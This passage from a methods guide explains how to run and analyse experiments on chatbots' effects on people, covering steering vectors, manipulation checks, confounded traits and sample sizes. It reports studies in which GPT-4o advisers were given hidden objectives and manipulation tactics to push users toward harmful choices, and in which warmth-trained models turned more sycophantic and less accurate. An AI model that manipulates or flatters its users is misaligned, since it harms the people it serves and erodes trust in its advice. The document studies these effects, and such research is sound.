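Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they describe as equal in scale and different only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. The later release was 3.50 points more persuasive, while their estimates imply that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add about 3.2 points. This is unusually direct evidence that a company's training decisions can change a model's influence on people. However, OpenAI made many changes between the two releases, and the experiment can't show which mattered. The models had also been told to persuade, so the result doesn't measure how much more the later release influenced people who asked it for ordinary help.

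The researchers also randomly assigned one of eight prompts, which instructed the model, for example, to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or present a lot of facts and evidence. The prompt to use facts had an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The gains in persuasion often came with a loss of accuracy. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

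| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not distinguishable from zero | +4.89 percentage points |
| The later GPT-4o release instead of the earlier one | +3.50 | −12.53 percentage points |

Prompting the later GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by misleading them. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Models in the more persuasive arms tended to make more checkable claims of every kind, and some of the extra claims were wrong.

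### Steering vectors

A prompt can ask for a little warmth or a lot, but it has no dial. Steering provides one by changing the numbers inside the model while it is working. A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Steering usually takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect contrasting examples, such as a warm and a cold reply to the same message.
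2. They use these examples to find a direction in the activations, the steering vector v. In the simplest method, they average the activations for each kind of example and subtract one average from the other.
3. While the model is writing, they replace the activations h at a chosen layer with h + λv. The later layers then work with the altered numbers.
4. They set the strength λ. A positive value strengthens the trait, a negative value weakens it, and zero leaves the model as it was.

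With only three activations, h might be (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and v might be (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). Adding λv to h gives (2.4, −0.8, −0.1) when λ = 1 and (1.8, −1.1, 0.8) when λ = −0.5. Real models have thousands of activations for each piece of text, but the arithmetic is the same. It does not change the model's weights, the values set in training.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used this technique to prepare a four-week trial of models that try to form a bond with the user, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The trait, which they called relationship-seeking, included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the relationship. Three language models generated example conversations, a fourth model graded them, and the researchers kept the 89% with high scores. This gave them 15,896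 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with one that avoided a relationship.

Instead of subtracting averages, they trained the vector directly, by minimising

loss = −E[ log σ( dβ · ( log [π(r_T | h + dv) / π(r_T | h)] − log [π(r_O | h + dv) / π(r_O | h)] ) ) ]

Here r_T is the relationship-seeking reply, r_O is the opposite one, and π is the probability the model gives to a reply. E is an average over the examples, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, limits how far the steered model departs from the original. The sign d is randomly +1 or −1. Training adjusts the same vector v so that adding it (d = +1) favours the relationship-seeking reply and subtracting it (d = −1) favours the opposite one.

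The researchers trained 32 candidate vectors at different layers of two sizes of Llama 3.1. They looked for one that changed the trait strongly without making the replies less coherent, and chose a vector at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model. Setting λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gave them five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to warm and sociable.

Equal increases in λ may not produce equal changes in behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of traits and found that a trait typically strengthened up to a moderate setting and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A researcher who assumed that a higher λ always meant more warmth could mislabel the arms.

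Kirk and colleagues therefore ran a calibration study before the main trial, in which 297 people judged the models. Each person rated three prepared conversations, one each from a model with a negative λ, the unsteered model and a model with a positive λ. They then talked to a model with a randomly chosen λ between −1.5 and 1.5 and rated that conversation too. Six scales measured the trait, including cold to warm and tool to friend, and three measured whether the replies were coherent, clear and grammatical. People also ranked replies from models with different values of λ.

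Ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, as a study of doses requires. Ratings of coherence showed no significant trend, so garbled replies are unlikely to explain much of any difference between the arms, though a study of this size could miss a slight loss of quality.

Kirk and colleagues also compared steering with prompting, using an automated grader to score relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Each unit of λ raised the score by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in a written prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. The models differed as well as the methods, and the results depend on how the researchers matched prompts to values of λ.

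The test of whether users could change the model's style is more convincing. Halfway through simulated conversations, the user asked the model to change its style, for example to talk like a close friend. Steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on the ten-point scale, while models relying on prompts shifted by 3.9 to 4.5. The unsteered Llama shifted about as much as the prompted models, so the stability came from the vector. But Kirk and colleagues report this result for λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any version in their main trial, and models steered less strongly may shift more.

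Steering can fail when the prompt gives the model competing instructions. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering changed a model's answers to a personality questionnaire, but the effect disappeared once the system prompt described a character for the model to play. This study used a different method to find its vectors and tested them on a multiple-choice task, so it does not refute Kirk and colleagues' result. Researchers should still test each vector with the prompts their participants' model will receive.

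Steering gives researchers precise control over the strength of a change, but it also changes behaviours they didn't intend to change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and measured 67 behaviours. Steering a single behaviour typically changed between 22 and 33 others. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of changing a model's output, including prompts and fine-tuning, on two small models. No steering method produced more of the intended change than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. This comparison mostly tested whether a model would bring up a given concept, which is a simpler change than altering how it relates to someone. Still, there is little reason to think steering changes fewer other things than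 a prompt does. The reasons to use it are that researchers can adjust its strength and users can't easily override it.

Steering requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't apply it to ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues also don't expect companies to use it to make models warmer. To compare their doses with real products, they had a model grade 100 commercial and open models on the same trait. The median model released in 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, which falls between two of the five versions, though two models with the same score can be friendly in quite different ways.

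### Checking how the models behaved

After building the arms, researchers need to confirm that the models in them behaved differently. They can run this manipulation check before, during or after the experiment, and each kind of check can miss something the others would catch.

Benchmarks are sets of standard questions that researchers put to each model in advance. Kirk and colleagues ran 12 of them, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For λ between −1 and 1, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's, so warmer versions were about as capable as colder ones. But warmer versions were much more sycophantic, with sycophancy rising from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Participants don't ask benchmark questions, and a model may behave differently during a long conversation about a personal matter such as a divorce.

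Graders can examine the conversations from the study. The graders are often language models, since people can't read thousands of transcripts. Ibrahim and colleagues ran tests before the study, had a model grade sampled conversations, and asked participants how much their chatbot had challenged them and how much it had validated them, explicitly and implicitly.

Participants' ratings measure what they perceived, which can differ from what the model did. Kirk and colleagues gave some models a memory of earlier conversations and gave others none. Participants could tell the difference, rating the models with memory 83.6 out of 100 for remembering and those without it 33.0. Yet among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised. An experimenter who relied on that rating alone could have concluded that a relationship-seeking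 style had improved the model's memory.

The most thorough check is to compare every conversation with the instructions. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, did this for a trial in which young adults thought about their careers over four days, either by answering questions in an online journal or by covering the same topics with a GPT-4o chatbot. The trial ran first with students, then with a larger national sample and a rewritten system prompt. In the second study, people who had used the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their career plans than those who had kept a journal.

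The researchers coded all 17,930 messages from the chatbot and its users. Two people independently coded a sample, and two language models coded the rest after matching the human coders on test items. In the second study, the system prompt told the chatbot not to be "overly agreeable or automatically validate everything the user says". The chatbot still praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its messages. Excluding brief openers such as "Great", about a third of its messages contained praise.

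The chatbot also praised people more or less regardless of what they said. It did so 48% to 57% of the time when someone was exploring options, describing a setback, revising a plan or giving a minimal answer, and 67% of the time after someone committed to something. The prompt also asked for "gently challenging" questions, but the chatbot challenged people in only 1.2% of its messages, and more than half of the participants never received a challenge. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but no plausible correction for this would make challenges common.

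| Behaviour | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction on praise | Do not overdo it | Do not validate automatically |
| Messages containing praise or reassurance | 84% | 52% |
| Instruction on challenging people | None | Ask gently challenging questions |
| Messages containing a challenge | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Instruction on length | Avoid long replies | One or two sentences |
| Messages of at most two sentences | 24% | 72% |

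Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot followed only rules that anyone could check by counting, such as a limit on length. This is a useful warning, but the results don't fully fit it. The first prompt told the chatbot to ask one question at a time, which is easy to check, yet about 40% of its messages asked for two or more answers. The stronger wording on praise may also have helped, but the participants changed along with the prompt, so the drop from 84% to 52% can't be attributed to the wording alone. Both studies used GPT-4o, and newer models may follow such instructions better or worse.

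### What an undelivered instruction does to the estimate

The chatbot people used in the trial often praised them and almost never challenged them. Random assignment still makes the comparison between this chatbot and the journal valid. But the comparison doesn't show that a gently challenging chatbot leaves people less committed than a journal does, as someone who had read only the second system prompt might conclude.

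When two arms differ only in their instructions, poor compliance usually shrinks the measured effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the outcome rises in proportion to the share of messages containing praise. The difference between the arms is then

difference = κ(p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares in the two arms, and κ is the effect of going from no praise to praise in every message. Say that κ is 1 point on a seven-point scale. The researchers intend one model to praise people in 90% of its messages and the other in 10%, which would produce a difference of 0.80 points. If the second model praises people in 52% of its messages instead, the difference is only 0.38 points. Readers who assume that the instructions worked will think praise has less than half its true effect.

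An experiment can't measure the effect of a behaviour that hardly differs between the models being compared. If researchers had randomly assigned people to prompts that produced challenges in 1.1% and 1.2% of messages, they would have found almost no difference due to challenges, even if being challenged greatly changed people's thinking. Such a null result would reflect how little the instruction changed the model's behaviour, and would not show whether challenges affect people.

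The 0.38 points still correctly estimate the effect of changing the instruction, which is what a company needs to know if it plans to use the same prompt with the same model. A company that could train a model to stop praising people needs κ instead. Researchers can try to estimate κ by dividing the measured difference by the difference in praise, here 0.38 ÷ 0.38 = 1. This works only if the effect is proportional to the amount of praise and the instruction affects people solely through praise. The two career prompts also changed how long the chatbot's messages were and how often it gave advice, so the same division would count the effects of those changes as effects of praise.

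Another apparent remedy, comparing people within one arm according to how the chatbot treated them, can mislead because that treatment is not randomly assigned. In the second career study, the share of messages containing praise ranged from 24% for one participant to 73% for another. People who received more praise reported more doubt about their careers, but people who were doubtful at the outset had drawn more praise from the chatbot. The link between praise and later doubt disappeared once Nepal and colleagues took initial doubt into account.

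Of 32 tests of how the chatbot's behaviour over the four days related to people's views at the end, only one survived correction for the number of tests. People whom the chatbot had asked more often to make a decision ended up with more doubt about their plans. This link has the same problem. Pressure may well have caused the doubt, because the chatbot kept asking when people hesitated, and the decisions it then obtained were weaker than others. But people's hesitation also caused the extra requests. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomise how often the chatbot asks, then count the requests to check that the frequency differed as intended.

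## Telling the property apart from what changes with it

Kirk and colleagues' warmer models were also more sycophantic. If one of them left people surer of a false belief, the cause could be its warmth, its sycophancy, or both. A change that alters several properties of a model at once is a bundled change. Random assignment can't separate the effects of these properties, because it assigns people to whole models rather than to warmth alone.

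Suppose people ask a chatbot whether coughing hard can stop a heart attack, which it can't, and then rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they believe that it can. Let Y(t, z) be the rating someone would give if the intended property were t and everything else about the chatbot's behaviour were z. Here t is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a plain one. The only other thing that changes is whether the answer is correct, so z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The averages in the table are invented.

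| | Correct answer (z = 0) | Wrong answer (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer (t = 0) | 20 | 50 |
| Warm answer (t = 1) | 15 | 65 |

People are readier to accept both corrections and mistakes from a warm chatbot. Now suppose that the plain model gets the question wrong 20% of the time, and that training it to be warm raises this to 30%. The average rating is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 with the plain model and 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 65 = 30 with the warm one. The experiment therefore reports an effect of +4, which mixes two things:

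E[Y(1, Z₁)] − E[Y(0, Z₀)] = (E[Y(1, Z₀)] − E[Y(0, Z₀)]) + (E[Y(1, Z₁)] − E[Y(1, Z₀)])

Z₀ is the plain model's mix of right and wrong answers, and Z₁ is the warm model's. A warm model that made as many mistakes as the plain one would produce an average belief in the myth of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25. The equation is then +4 = (25 − 26) + (30 − 25). Warmth alone reduced belief in the myth by one point, and the extra mistakes increased it by five.

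Both +4 and −1 are correct, but they measure different effects. A developer deciding whether to release the warm model needs the total effect of the training, +4, because users will get the mistakes along with the warmth. A psychologist who thinks that friendliness makes people credulous needs the effect of warmth alone, −1, and would be wrong to cite the +4 as support. The developer may also want the −1 if there is another way to make the model warm. According to the table, a warm model that always got the question right would bring the average down to 15.

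The total effect is specific to one way of training one model, and another way of making it warm could add more mistakes or none. The effect of warmth alone depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. At the warm model's error rate, a plain chatbot would produce an average of 29, so warmth would add a point instead of removing one.

### What else changes when a model becomes warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how much else can change when a model is trained to be warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models (Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama) on the rewritten replies, and asked each warm model and its original version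 questions with checkable answers.

| Type of question | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 percentage points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 percentage points |
| Trivia | 4.9 percentage points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and a regression over all models and tasks put the average increase at 7.43 points. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above this average. The increase grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed deference to the model. In a summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) uses the coughing question as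 an example, saying that most models call the claim a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. When the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it, accuracy often fell too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

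This is good evidence that something about the warm replies caused the errors, but weaker evidence that the cause was friendliness. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. They also counted "validating language" as part of warmth, alongside empathy and an informal tone, so some of the added sycophancy may have come from the validation. One can tell someone that their worry is understandable without agreeing that the Earth is flat, but a model trained on thousands of validating replies may not learn the difference.

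The study tested models and had no human participants. But an experiment that randomly assigns people to these warm models or their originals will also randomise how many false answers they get. Other kinds of training can change even more about a model. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on research in which models trained to behave badly at one narrow task also gave malicious advice on unrelated ones.

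### Crossing two properties

The most direct remedy is a factorial design, in which researchers create all four cells of the coughing table and randomly assign people to them. Cheng and colleagues used one in study 2a, varying the tone of a reply separately from the side it took.

In the coughing example, a factorial experiment would show that warmth lowers belief in the myth by 5 points when the answer is correct and raises it by 15 when the answer is wrong. Researchers often report the average of the two, +5, as the "main effect" of warmth. But that average gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, so it applies to a chatbot that is wrong half the time. At the plain model's error rate of 20%, the effect is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 15 = −1. To apply the result to a real product, a reader needs the results for each cell and the product's error rate.

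Getting a model to stay warm and accurate while a sad user insists on something false is much harder than writing a warm, accurate paragraph. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether training on examples of kind but honest disagreement would be enough. The number of arms also doubles with each added property, so crossing five properties takes 32 arms. Researchers can only cross properties they have thought of, and a model that becomes warmer may also become wordier, vaguer or less willing to ask questions.

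Even sycophancy may need to be split into two properties, how slanted the advice is and how informative it is. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, considers an AI adviser that aims both to be accurate and to please the person it advises. Such an adviser slants its advice towards what the person would like to believe and bases it less on the facts. People who know about the slant can correct for it, but they still learn less than they would from an adviser that aimed only at accuracy. An experiment that varied the slant but kept the advice equally informative would miss that loss.

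### Adding one component at a time

Instead of building every combination, researchers can start with a plain model and add one component per arm. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did this with 233 participants and three versions of GPT-4o:

- The neutral adviser had instructions to give unbiased help that served the user.
- The adviser with a hidden objective had instructions to promote a particular bad option. Its prompt offered 100 points if the user came to prefer that option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.
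- The adviser with tactics had the same hidden objective and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

Each participant considered three imaginary decisions, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a website for clothes) or about personal troubles (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). Every decision had one option designed to be best and three designed to be harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget and one with a costly subscription. For personal troubles, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options out of ten, talked to their adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again.

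| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, personal troubles | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, personal troubles | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the adviser helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
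| Found the adviser helpful, personal troubles | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, personal troubles | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

These figures come from the version the researchers posted online in February 2025. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, but the effect sizes in the text match the ones in the table.

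The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in this version, the shift towards inferior options was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal troubles, and that the misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) instead reports that people chose bad options five to eight times more often. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the two claims are very different. If 28% of people choose badly, multiplying the odds by five raises the share to 66%, which is less than two and a half times as many.

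An adviser working against its users clearly harmed them in these scenarios, at least as judged by the options they said they preferred. It is less clear which part of the adviser's instructions was responsible. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough, but they also gave both manipulative advisers a framework for reasoning, before each reply, about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions, and about the vulnerabilities that went with the user's personality. All three advisers had a profile of the user's personality, but only the manipulative ones were told to use it in this way. The 33-point increase for purchases is therefore the combined effect of the objective and the framework. A fourth arm, with the same framework but told to use it for the user's benefit, would have helped to separate the two.

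The comparison between the second and third advisers is cleaner, because only the list of tactics changed. People's choices barely differed between the two, but the estimate is imprecise. The percentages imply about 38 people per arm for each kind of decision. If each person made three decisions, the 95% interval around the difference of −1.8 points for purchases extends at least 13 points either way. A list that made manipulation noticeably more or less effective could easily have produced the same result.

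Even a difference of exactly zero would not show that manipulation tactics don't work. GPT-4o can charm people without a list of tactics, so the adviser without the list may have used many of the same ones. Sabour and colleagues counted tactics in the replies of the adviser with the list, and 46% of its replies about personal troubles tried to induce pleasure. Readers would need the same count for the other manipulative adviser to know whether the list changed anything. The tactics could also have persuaded some people and put others off. For purchases, the share of people who mentioned an ulterior motive rose from 13% to 29%, although that is only about 11 people instead of 5.

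The order in which researchers add components also matters. This design estimates what tactics add to an adviser that already has a harmful objective, so it does not test what they would add to an honest one.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians make decisions about anonymised cases with the same model under two sets of instructions. One told the model to steer the physician towards the correct option and the other towards a harmful one, with both options defined by an expert panel's consensus. The physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time under the first set and 49% under the second. Since the model was told to steer in both conditions, steering alone can't explain this difference. But, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, there was no neutral arm, so we can't tell how much of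 the 47-point gap is harm from the second set of instructions and how much is help from the first.

### Adjusting for the rest of the text

When researchers can't build texts that differ in only one way, they can try to correct for the other differences statistically. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use information from inside the model that wrote the texts. Their method has four main steps:

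1. An open model writes texts with and without the feature of interest, or repeats existing texts word for word. Each reader gets texts at random and responds to them.
2. The researchers record the model's internal representation R of each text, which consists of activations from its last layer. For the small version of Llama 3 that they used, R is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. They train a neural network to condense R into a summary f(R) which, together with the feature, predicts how readers respond. They call this summary a deconfounder.
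4. They estimate how likely a text with a given summary is to have the feature, and use this to compare texts that have the feature with similar ones that don't.

Researchers want to estimate the effect of the property alone, E[Y(1, U) − Y(0, U)], where U is everything else in the text that affects the reader (z in the coughing example). The method uses R because the model produces the text from it, so R must contain everything in the text that could matter. But researchers can't hold all of R constant. R determines the text, and the text determines whether the feature is present, so a warm text and a plain one never have the same R, and there would be nothing to compare. The summary therefore has to leave out the feature and keep the rest.

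Imai and Nakamura tried the method on an older experiment in which 1,886 voters rated biographies of politicians from 0 to 100. Biographies that mention military service also tend to differ in length, education and family details. After adjustment for these differences, mentioning military service raised ratings by an estimated 4.9 points (interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two earlier methods that learned their own representations of the text gave −4.3 and an implausibly large +45.7 for the same data, and all the methods produced intervals that excluded zero.

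The method assumes that the prompt behind each reader's text is chosen at random, that the text alone determines whether the feature is present, and that the model always writes the same text from the same internal state. It also assumes separability, which means that the feature can be changed without changing the other things that affect readers. This assumption is the most likely to fail. Military service can be removed from a biography while everything else stays the same, but if warmth by definition includes validation, removing the validation also changes the warmth. When Imai and Nakamura simulated data that violated separability, every method they tested performed poorly, including their own.

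Researchers can detect a failure by checking whether the summary predicts almost perfectly which texts have the feature. If it does, the two kinds of text overlap too little to compare. Researchers can also have a person or a model rewrite the texts so that only the feature changes, then collect new responses and see whether the estimate stays the same. This requires a second experiment but tests the assumption directly.

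In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for steered models. Steering towards one feature tends to change others, so simply comparing strongly and weakly steered texts generally gives a biased estimate of that feature's effect. Correcting for this by controlling for an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model that summarises the text, is difficult because a good embedding also contains the steered feature. In their tests, the embedding predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to.

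Their remedy is to predict each number in the embedding from the feature, subtract the prediction and control for what remains. They prove that the error in the estimated effect is then at most 2Lδ, where L is how strongly readers' responses depend on the other features and δ is how much those features still differ between the groups after the adjustment. If L is 10 points per unit and δ is 0.1 units, the estimate is off by at most 2 points.

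Feldman and colleagues tested the remedy by generating 607,500 steered texts with three open models and simulating readers' responses with a true average effect of 5. Controlling for the full embedding gave substantially biased estimates. Subtracting the predictions first made both the bias and the typical error much smaller.

That shows the danger of controlling for too much, but it is an easy test of the remedy. Suppose every warm text is also one sentence longer than its plain counterpart. Subtracting whatever warmth predicts would remove the difference in length from the controls, so the effect of the extra sentence would count as an effect of warmth. The proof allows for this, since δ stays large, but the simulation doesn't test it, because Feldman and colleagues generated the responses from the embeddings after the subtraction had removed such differences. In an experiment on people,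 where responses depend on the whole text, the method's estimate of the feature's effect could instead be close to the total effect.

### Conversations that users help to write

Both statistical methods deal with texts that a model writes alone. In a conversation, the user writes part of the text and influences the rest. In the career trial, for example, the chatbot gave doubtful participants more praise. Imai and Nakamura advise against using models with memory, but a chatbot needs the earlier messages to hold a conversation.

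The experiment randomises the model but not the conversation. Trying to correct for this afterwards by comparing only conversations of the same length or tone can create an apparent effect where none exists.

In another invented experiment, 200 people discuss a quarrel with a neutral chatbot and 200 with a flattering one. Half of each group are stubborn and half are reflective. Neither chatbot changes how willing people are to apologise. On a seven-point scale of willingness, stubborn people end up at 2 and reflective people at 6, whichever chatbot they use. But stubborn people argue with the neutral chatbot, so most of their conversations with it are long, whereas they have nothing to argue about with the flattering one.

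| Chatbot and type of person | Long conversations | Short conversations | Willingness to apologise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, stubborn | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| Neutral, reflective | 20 | 80 | 6 |
| Flattering, stubborn | 20 | 80 | 2 |
| Flattering, reflective | 20 | 80 | 6 |

The average is 4 in both arms, so the experiment correctly finds no effect. Among people who had short conversations, the average is 5.2 with the neutral chatbot and 4 with the flattering one, so flattery seems to make them less willing to apologise by 1.2 points. Among people who had long conversations, the averages are 2.8 and 4, so flattery seems to make them *more* willing by the same amount. A standard regression that adjusts for conversation length gives an effect of −0.44.

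These results come from comparing different kinds of people. People who have short conversations with the neutral chatbot are usually reflective, while those who have short conversations with the flattering one are equally likely to be reflective or stubborn. Random assignment made the groups alike, but sorting people by conversation length, which the chatbot influenced, made them different again. More participants would only make the false effect look more certain. Discarding short conversations because people "didn't engage" causes the same problem.

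If the researchers had measured stubbornness before the conversation, they could have adjusted for it safely, because the chatbot could not have affected it. They can also treat conversation length as an outcome and compare it between the arms. In the example, the neutral chatbot produced 100 long conversations and the flattering one produced 40, and that difference is an effect of the assignment.

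Ibrahim and colleagues made an adjustment of this kind to test whether their warm models made more errors because they wrote less. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' replies 877, and holding length constant reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99. Because the training itself shortened the replies, the 6.99 is not the total effect of the training. Nor is it the effect of warmth alone without further assumptions, since other factors, such as the difficulty of a question, could affect both the length of an answer and its accuracy. The two figures are so close that the paper's conclusion hardly depends on the adjustment, but the adjustment could matter more in an experiment with a smaller effect or a larger difference in length.

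### Evidence for a mechanism

Researchers often want to explain why a model affected people. Cheng and colleagues suggested that flattery makes people less willing to make amends because it narrows their attention to themselves. A common way to test this kind of explanation is to measure how often the other person comes up in each conversation, then check whether the effect of flattery shrinks when this is held constant. This analysis can go wrong in the same way as the adjustment for length, because stubborn users may both steer the conversation away from the other person and refuse to apologise. It works only if nothing else influences both what comes up in the conversation and what the person does afterwards, and randomly assigning the model does not ensure that.

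A better test would also randomise the proposed mechanism. Researchers could cross flattering and neutral chatbots with an instruction to describe the other person's point of view in every reply, or never to mention it. If flattery reduced willingness to apologise by 1 point when the chatbots behaved as usual, but by only 0.3 points when both described the other side every time, that would be good evidence that leaving out the other person's point of view matters. If the reduction stayed at 1 point, the result would count against that explanation.

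The same approach works for simpler explanations. If an AI might be persuasive only because it answers quickly, researchers can slow its replies to human speed and test whether it still persuades people.

Such a test still needs a manipulation check. A flattering reply that keeps returning to the other person's feelings may no longer seem flattering, and the effect would then shrink for that reason instead. Researchers should count how often each chatbot mentions the other person and have people who don't know the chatbots' instructions rate how flattering the replies are. If the ratings drop along with the effect, researchers still can't tell which explanation is right, and the next experiment needs replies that describe the other person's side and are just as flattering as before.

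## How many people, models and scenarios are needed, and what spoils the comparison

Once the models in the two arms differ in the right way, researchers have to decide how many people to assign to each. With too few, chance differences between the groups can hide a real effect. An experiment's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal arms and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people each arm needs is

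n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in SD. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect has to be a further 0.84 standard errors out for 80% of estimates to pass that mark.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported effects at both ends of the range. One openly persuasive conversation changed people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly slipped in arguments changed them by 0.034 SD. By the formula, an experiment needs about 121 people per arm to detect the first effect and about 13,600 to detect the second.

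For the smaller effect, Velez and colleagues compared only 1,154 people with 1,412. They made up much of the shortfall by adjusting for what they already knew about the participants, including up to six earlier answers about basic income. If such information explains a share R² of the variation in the outcome, adjusting for it multiplies the required number of people by 1 − R². The adjustment cut the standard error from roughly 0.04 SD to 0.018 SD, which is like having four or five times as many participants. Even at this precision, a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction, would detect a true effect of 0.034 SD only about 60% of the time.

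Researchers have to choose d before they know the true effect, and using a large estimate from an earlier study is risky. Suppose they plan for 0.36 SD and recruit 121 people per arm, but the true effect is 0.10 SD. The standard error is about 0.13, so only estimates beyond 0.25 SD are significant. The result will be significant about 12% of the time, and when it is, the estimate will be at least two and a half times too large. Planning for the smallest effect that would change someone's decision is safer.

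Detecting a difference in effect between two kinds of people, each making up half of the participants, takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.060 SD among people who had trusted their chatbot beforehand and 0.021 SD among the rest, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

### Models as a sample

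The formula above deals only with people. Suppose researchers fine-tune one model to be warm and another to be plain, assign 400 people to each and find a clear difference. They have shown that these two models affect people differently, but repeating the training with new examples would produce a slightly different warm model, which might affect people more or less. With one model per arm, the researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from training for warmth and how much from the peculiarities of these two models.

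The psychologist Herbert Clark described the same mistake in research on language in 1973. Experimenters were testing many readers on a few words and drawing conclusions about whole classes of words. Wolsiefer explains Clark's point that such results extend to other people "but only if the exact same stimuli are used". Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the problem throughout their own field, where a few photographs of faces might represent a whole ethnic group. They proposed treating the stimuli as a random sample from a larger set, as researchers already treated participants.

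*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) discusses a closer parallel to AI experiments, in which therapists deliver different treatments. If each treatment has only one therapist, a difference in skill between the therapists will look like a difference between the treatments.

If each arm has M models and n people, who are divided evenly among the models, the variance of the difference between the arms is

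Var = 2(σm² / M + σ² / n)

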